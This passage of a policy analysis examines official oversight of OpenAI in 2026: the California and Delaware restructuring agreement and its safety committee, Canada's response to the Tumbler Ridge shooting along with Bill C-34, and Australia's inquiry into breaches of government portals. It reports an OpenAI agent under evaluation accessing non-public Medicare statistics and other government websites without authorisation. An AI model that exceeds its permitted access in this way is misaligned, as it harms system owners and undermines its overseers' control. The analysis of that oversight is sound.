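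There is also no public sign that the committee ordered the training pauses. OpenAI announced in August that it was pausing some work on its Astra model. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) said this might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model over cyber concerns. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The committee may have approved these steps privately. Who decided matters because managers can lift a pause they chose themselves but should not be able to lift one the committee required.

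The committee may also lack the means to find problems itself. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

In September the nonprofit added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, so he appears to be the second separate director the agreement required. California's wording leaves a small doubt, because it calls for a "current" nonprofit director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean someone already on that board in October 2025. Delaware's terms, as Jennings summarised them, require only that there be two such directors.

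Christiano also advises CAISI, which tests OpenAI's models. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, says he will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment puts an outspoken sceptic on the committee, though he still depends on the company's staff for much of his information.

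That source of information may be fragile. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), three dismissed safety employees appealed to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies, warning that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their side of a disputed dismissal. If they are right, the committee will hear about the next ignored warning late or not at all.

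### What the two officials did

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of the month. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he described it as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI. The subpoena suggests that the meetings promised in the memorandum had not given him enough information, but nothing about those meetings is public.

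On 16 November, California's attorney general sued both OpenAI's nonprofit and its public benefit corporation. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled the public about its precautions. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

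The claims, as reported, rest on nuisance and consumer-protection law, not on the 2025 agreement. Those laws fit the facts better because the agreement requires a process for safety decisions but does not forbid a badly contained test. However, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Bonta's main accusation, that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If he can prove that the directors put growth and rapid development first when they made safety decisions, he may also have a claim under the agreement, which preserves his other legal rights.

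Jennings has taken no publicly known action over the incidents, though she may have raised them with OpenAI in private. After the restructuring, she told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", but over a year later nobody had publicly enforced the terms in either state.

### Whether the terms were strong enough

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against this, but two delays of unknown length do not show that the committee would stop a release worth billions. Experts quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* also saw many ways for the for-profit company to end up in charge.

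The overlap between the boards is the most serious of these. Before Christiano joined, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the PBC's board, and six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The nonprofit can dismiss PBC directors who neglect safety, but its board would mostly be dismissing its own members. The agreement requires directors to take annual training on their separate duties, which is a weak remedy for a conflict of interest.

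Investors have some power over the board too. A two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a PBC director, though shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in a year. Removal would be difficult if the nonprofit opposed it, because the nonprofit held 26% of the shares after the restructuring and the others would need about nine-tenths of the rest. The nonprofit's finances may be a subtler problem. It receives more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to favour speed.

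Jennings defended the result as a governance structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Her office had spent a year on the review and hired outside lawyers and financial advisers. The officials' strongest argument is that OpenAI's first proposal would have given the nonprofit no say over safety. Not For Private Gain accepts that the final terms improved substantially on that proposal, but considers them weaker than the previous structure, in which the nonprofit controlled the whole business.

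Critics have a better case against the terms that serve California. The memorandum's first numbered term keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state, and its opening pages include praise for the company's jobs and tax revenue. Those benefits have little to do with protecting a charity meant to benefit all of humanity. They also show a weakness of private bargaining, which lets an official seek local advantages along with safety terms. The Economic Security Project belongs to a coalition of more than 60 California groups that has asked Bonta to revisit the agreement.

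Even with these flaws, the terms are firmer than the White House commitments or the Accord of September 2026. OpenAI cannot withdraw from the California agreement by publishing a new policy, and the attorney general, who has the power to sue, is entitled to regular meetings. How much the terms constrain OpenAI depends on whether the attorney general at the time is willing to confront one of the state's largest employers.

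This power is also hard to use against other AI companies. Google, Meta and xAI are not controlled by charities, and neither is Anthropic, although it is a public benefit corporation. An attorney general who wanted a similar safety committee at one of them would have no charity restructuring to object to. Consumer-protection law applies to all these companies, and at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT. But such suits usually follow an injury, while the charity review let officials bargain over safety beforehand.

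OpenAI's planned stock-market listing, which its finance chief expects in 2027 or sooner, could give the attorneys general another opportunity to intervene. OpenAI would have to give 21 days' notice only if the listing changed control of the PBC or materially reduced the nonprofit's special voting rights. Bonta or his successor would have those 21 days to decide whether to go to court.

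## Ministers' demands on OpenAI in Canada and Australia

Ministers in Canada and Australia made demands of OpenAI in 2026 without any power comparable to the attorneys general's ability to go to court over its restructuring. In Canada, OpenAI had banned a user from ChatGPT without telling the police, and that user later committed a mass shooting. In Australia, one of its agents had entered a government health portal, and the company took weeks to report it. Officials in both countries questioned executives and raised the possibility of new laws.

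### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the closure and reported that her messages referred to gun violence, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

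O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the user's account in June 2025. Staff then reviewed whether she had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned her but did not contact the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. When her name became public after the shooting, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It then gave that account to the police too.

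It is unclear whether OpenAI broke any rule by staying silent. A provision of Canadian privacy law permits but does not require a company to disclose personal information without consent when an emergency threatens someone's life. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) describes it as uncertain whether current law imposes any duty to report.

Canada also had a voluntary code for generative AI, which the government launched in September 2023 as a stopgap until Parliament passed an AI bill. That bill lapsed in January 2025. Companies that signed the code promised to monitor their systems for harmful uses and keep a record of incidents, but the code did not specify when to call the police, and no regulator checked compliance. OpenAI was not among the first signatories, which were mostly Canadian firms such as Cohere and BlackBerry. Even a signatory could have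 complied with the code by banning the account and logging the incident, without calling the police.

### What ministers demanded and OpenAI promised

Solomon summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa on 24 February, where they also met the ministers of justice, public safety and culture. The ministers left disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", BetaKit reported, and Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly. Two days later, O’Leary sent her letter, in which OpenAI promised to:

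- keep improving its criteria for telling the police about users, in consultation with the Canadian government and experts;
- set up direct contacts with Canadian police;
- direct users in distress to help in their own area;
- get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use.

Solomon replied that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for carrying this out. On 4 March he spoke by video call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Solomon's statement in Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026), Altman agreed to provide a report on the company's new systems for identifying high-risk users. Solomon also said OpenAI would apply its new standards to cases it had previously flagged, and send the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) any it should have reported. BetaKit's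 *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* pointed out that most of the other promises repeated the letter.

The review of old cases was probably the most useful thing Solomon asked for. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria "several months ago", which means before the shooting, so ministers cannot take full credit for the change. Under the revised criteria, staff can refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and she said they would have referred the account banned in June 2025. But she did not say whether OpenAI had rechecked its earlier bans when it loosened the criteria. If it had, the police might have heard about Van Rootselaar before February.

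### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

Outsiders have little evidence of whether OpenAI has reviewed the old cases. Its spokesperson did not specifically confirm the review to BetaKit, and the company would not comment on it to The Logic for the article *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

Solomon did get one outside check, from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government research body he asked to examine OpenAI's safeguards. On 10 April he announced that the institute had access to all of the company's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. It isn't clear whether the institute published the report. Experts could judge from the protocols whether the criteria are sensible, but they would need a sample of flagged conversations to see how well staff apply them.

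British Columbia's government became less patient. In February, Premier David Eby credited OpenAI with telling police what it knew after the attack. He also called its earlier silence a "colossal, horrific mistake" and asked for a national reporting threshold with penalties for companies that ignore it (Castanet, *Solomon to meet OpenAI CEO Altman in wake of mass killings*). Altman apologised in April. On 21 September the province sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company should have alerted the police. Attorney General Niki Sharma said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it had promised (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*).

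No court has ruled on these claims. But if the case goes ahead, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents, which ministers could not do in a meeting. British Columbia's chief coroner has also announced an inquest that will consider the role of AI.

### What Bill C-34 would require

On 10 June the federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which covers chatbots as well as social media. The government argued that "voluntary action by digital services has not kept pace" with online harms (Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*). A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules, with penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

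Even so, the bill would not give Eby the mandatory reporting he wanted. Under section 17 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the Commission would have to issue guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than the one OpenAI used in June 2025, because the danger need not be imminent. However, a company that ignored a guideline would not automatically be breaking the law. JURIST reports that companies would have to disclose their criteria for notifying the police. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) interprets the bill as requiring companies to be transparent about such policies rather than to report.

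The bill is stricter on crisis support. If a user expresses an intention to kill someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and refer them to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. The user could still close the window, and the operator would not have to tell anyone else.

| OpenAI's promise | What is known about it | Closest rule in Bill C-34 |
|---|---|---|
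| Broader criteria for telling the police | OpenAI says it has adopted them, and the AI Safety Institute has access to its protocols | Guidelines on when operators "should" notify the RCMP |
| Direct contact with the RCMP | Promised in February and March, with few details | Guidelines on how to send the information |
| Local help for users in distress | Promised in February and March, with few details | Binding duty to direct users to a crisis service staffed by people |
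| Better detection of banned users who return | OpenAI set no target or date in its letter | No specific duty |
| Review of past cases | Solomon says Altman confirmed it, but OpenAI would not discuss it publicly | No specific duty |

Officials estimated that the bill would take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*. On that schedule, the Commission would start work around the end of 2028, almost three years after the shooting. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticised the government for leaving dozens of key issues to regulations. The bill was still in committee at the start of December, when Culture Minister Marc Miller said he was open to "reasonable" amendments (Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*).

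### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public statistics on a portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model. OpenAI says the model was searching for answers and reached no personal health records. The company learned of the breach in August, while reviewing past incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. It told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

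Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breaches public in late September and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. The breaches involved at least five federal and state government websites.

OpenAI probably had no clear duty to report sooner. Australia's main data-breach rules require an organisation to report unauthorised access to personal information it holds. They were not written for a company whose own software has entered someone else's system and read statistics there. In 2024 a Senate committee recommended an AI law that would have treated general-purpose models as high-risk (TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*), but the government later chose to rely mainly on existing laws. OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but these suggest that companies share sensitive details with their home government, which for OpenAI is the United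 States.

A parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney on 6 October, after Altman had declined to appear. Kwon apologised and called the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had emailed technical staff because it saw the breach as a technical matter. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him as saying that the company had been trying to devise a standard for its own "voluntary actions". This suggests that it had no agreed procedure with the Australian government.

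Kwon promised that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information. He also said that it monitored models in real time during tests and that an alarm went off if one used the internet in an unintended way. As evidence, he said that the week before, OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. This is better evidence of a change than anything OpenAI has offered publicly in Canada, because the state can compare its own server records with the time it received the warning.

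The government set up a task force to investigate the breaches and began considering whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. Prosecution could be difficult because the main offence of unauthorised access requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Officials were also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome, according to ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

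### How much each government had to take on trust

Both governments learned what had happened largely from OpenAI or the press. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Once Australian officials knew where to look, they could check their own systems to see what the agent had opened. They still had to rely on OpenAI to tell them why the agent had gone there and whether it had visited other sites.

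Canada's ministers had even less to check, because OpenAI held the conversations on its servers and by early March had not shown them to the government, although it had given information to the RCMP. Ministers were therefore asking for a new reporting threshold without having read the messages that fell below the old one. They could not tell whether OpenAI's June 2025 decision was a reasonable judgement on vague remarks or an obvious mistake.

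The Australian response also left unverified Kwon's claim that OpenAI had found no incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public. The claim depends on the company's own search through about 50 petabytes of data, most of which no government could realistically check. The search was extensive, costing more than US$500,000 a day, and OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. The committee also had to rely on Anthropic's own account when the company told the same hearing that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breaches in Australia.

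### Why OpenAI responded

The threat of a law probably had some effect in Canada, since OpenAI sent its list of commitments within days of Fraser's warning. O'Leary wrote that the meeting had shown the company that Canadians expected "continued concrete action". But OpenAI was also facing public anger over the deaths of children, so it might have made similar promises without the warning.

Pressure from ministers cannot explain why OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach, because the company sent its email before Albanese or the committee had made any public demand. That pressure may have had more influence on what came later, including the apology and the promise of faster notice. OpenAI does not seem to have feared compulsory reporting. Kwon said that a disclosure framework would set "clear expectations", and it would presumably apply to OpenAI's competitors as well.

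The evidence that OpenAI feared losing government sales is weaker. Neither government appears to have publicly threatened to stop buying its products, and both were keen on the industry. Australia wanted American AI companies to invest there, and Solomon described AI as an "enormous opportunity" after his call with Altman. Ministers who want a company's investment may struggle to threaten it convincingly.

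### Privacy and promises made under pressure

Ministers can get a promise from a company in days, but people outside the meeting have no chance to object, which matters most when the promise is to report more people to the police. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist (2026) argued that a conversation with a chatbot is more like a private message than a public post. Canada's previous online-safety bill exempted private messages and did not generally require companies to search for harmful content. The government had added these protections after critics said an earlier proposal would encourage surveillance and rapid reports to the police. Geist warned that making AI companies report users would revive the same concerns, because a company cannot find dangerous users without analysing private conversations.

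Bill C-34 keeps the rule that operators need not search for harmful content, apart from possible rules against uploads of child sexual abuse material. But its exemption for private messages covers social media and other online services, not chatbots. The bill's guidelines on notifying the police depend partly on monitoring that Parliament would not require, because OpenAI will have less to report if it reads fewer conversations.

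Mistakes are also likely because attackers are rare. Suppose five million Canadians use a chatbot and five of them are planning an attack. A system that catches four of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand other users would flag about 5,000 innocent people. Human reviewers can clear most of these people, but reviewers also make mistakes, and the review that ended without a report in June 2025 was done by humans. Someone who expects a visit from the police may also stop confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

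Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, accepts that reporting every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, but objects to a private reporting threshold because the public cannot tell whether it works. Both problems remain if ministers persuade a company to lower its threshold and the company does not publish the new one.

The review of old cases also raises a question about Canada's constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, which is more relevant here than the question American courts can ask about whether officials coerced a company into suppressing speech. Canadian courts can treat a private search as the government's if it would not have happened in the same way without officials' involvement. Someone charged because of the review might argue that OpenAI had searched their conversations on Solomon's behalf.

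Ministers had a good reason not to wait for Parliament, since OpenAI's files might have contained another user who was planning an attack. But they could have asked the company to publish its new criteria, except for details that would help people avoid detection, and had the privacy commissioner review them. OpenAI agreed to consider how to involve Canadian privacy experts in reviewing high-risk cases. The Digital Safety Commission would have to take privacy and freedom of expression into account when writing its guidelines, but by then OpenAI would have been using its looser criteria for years.
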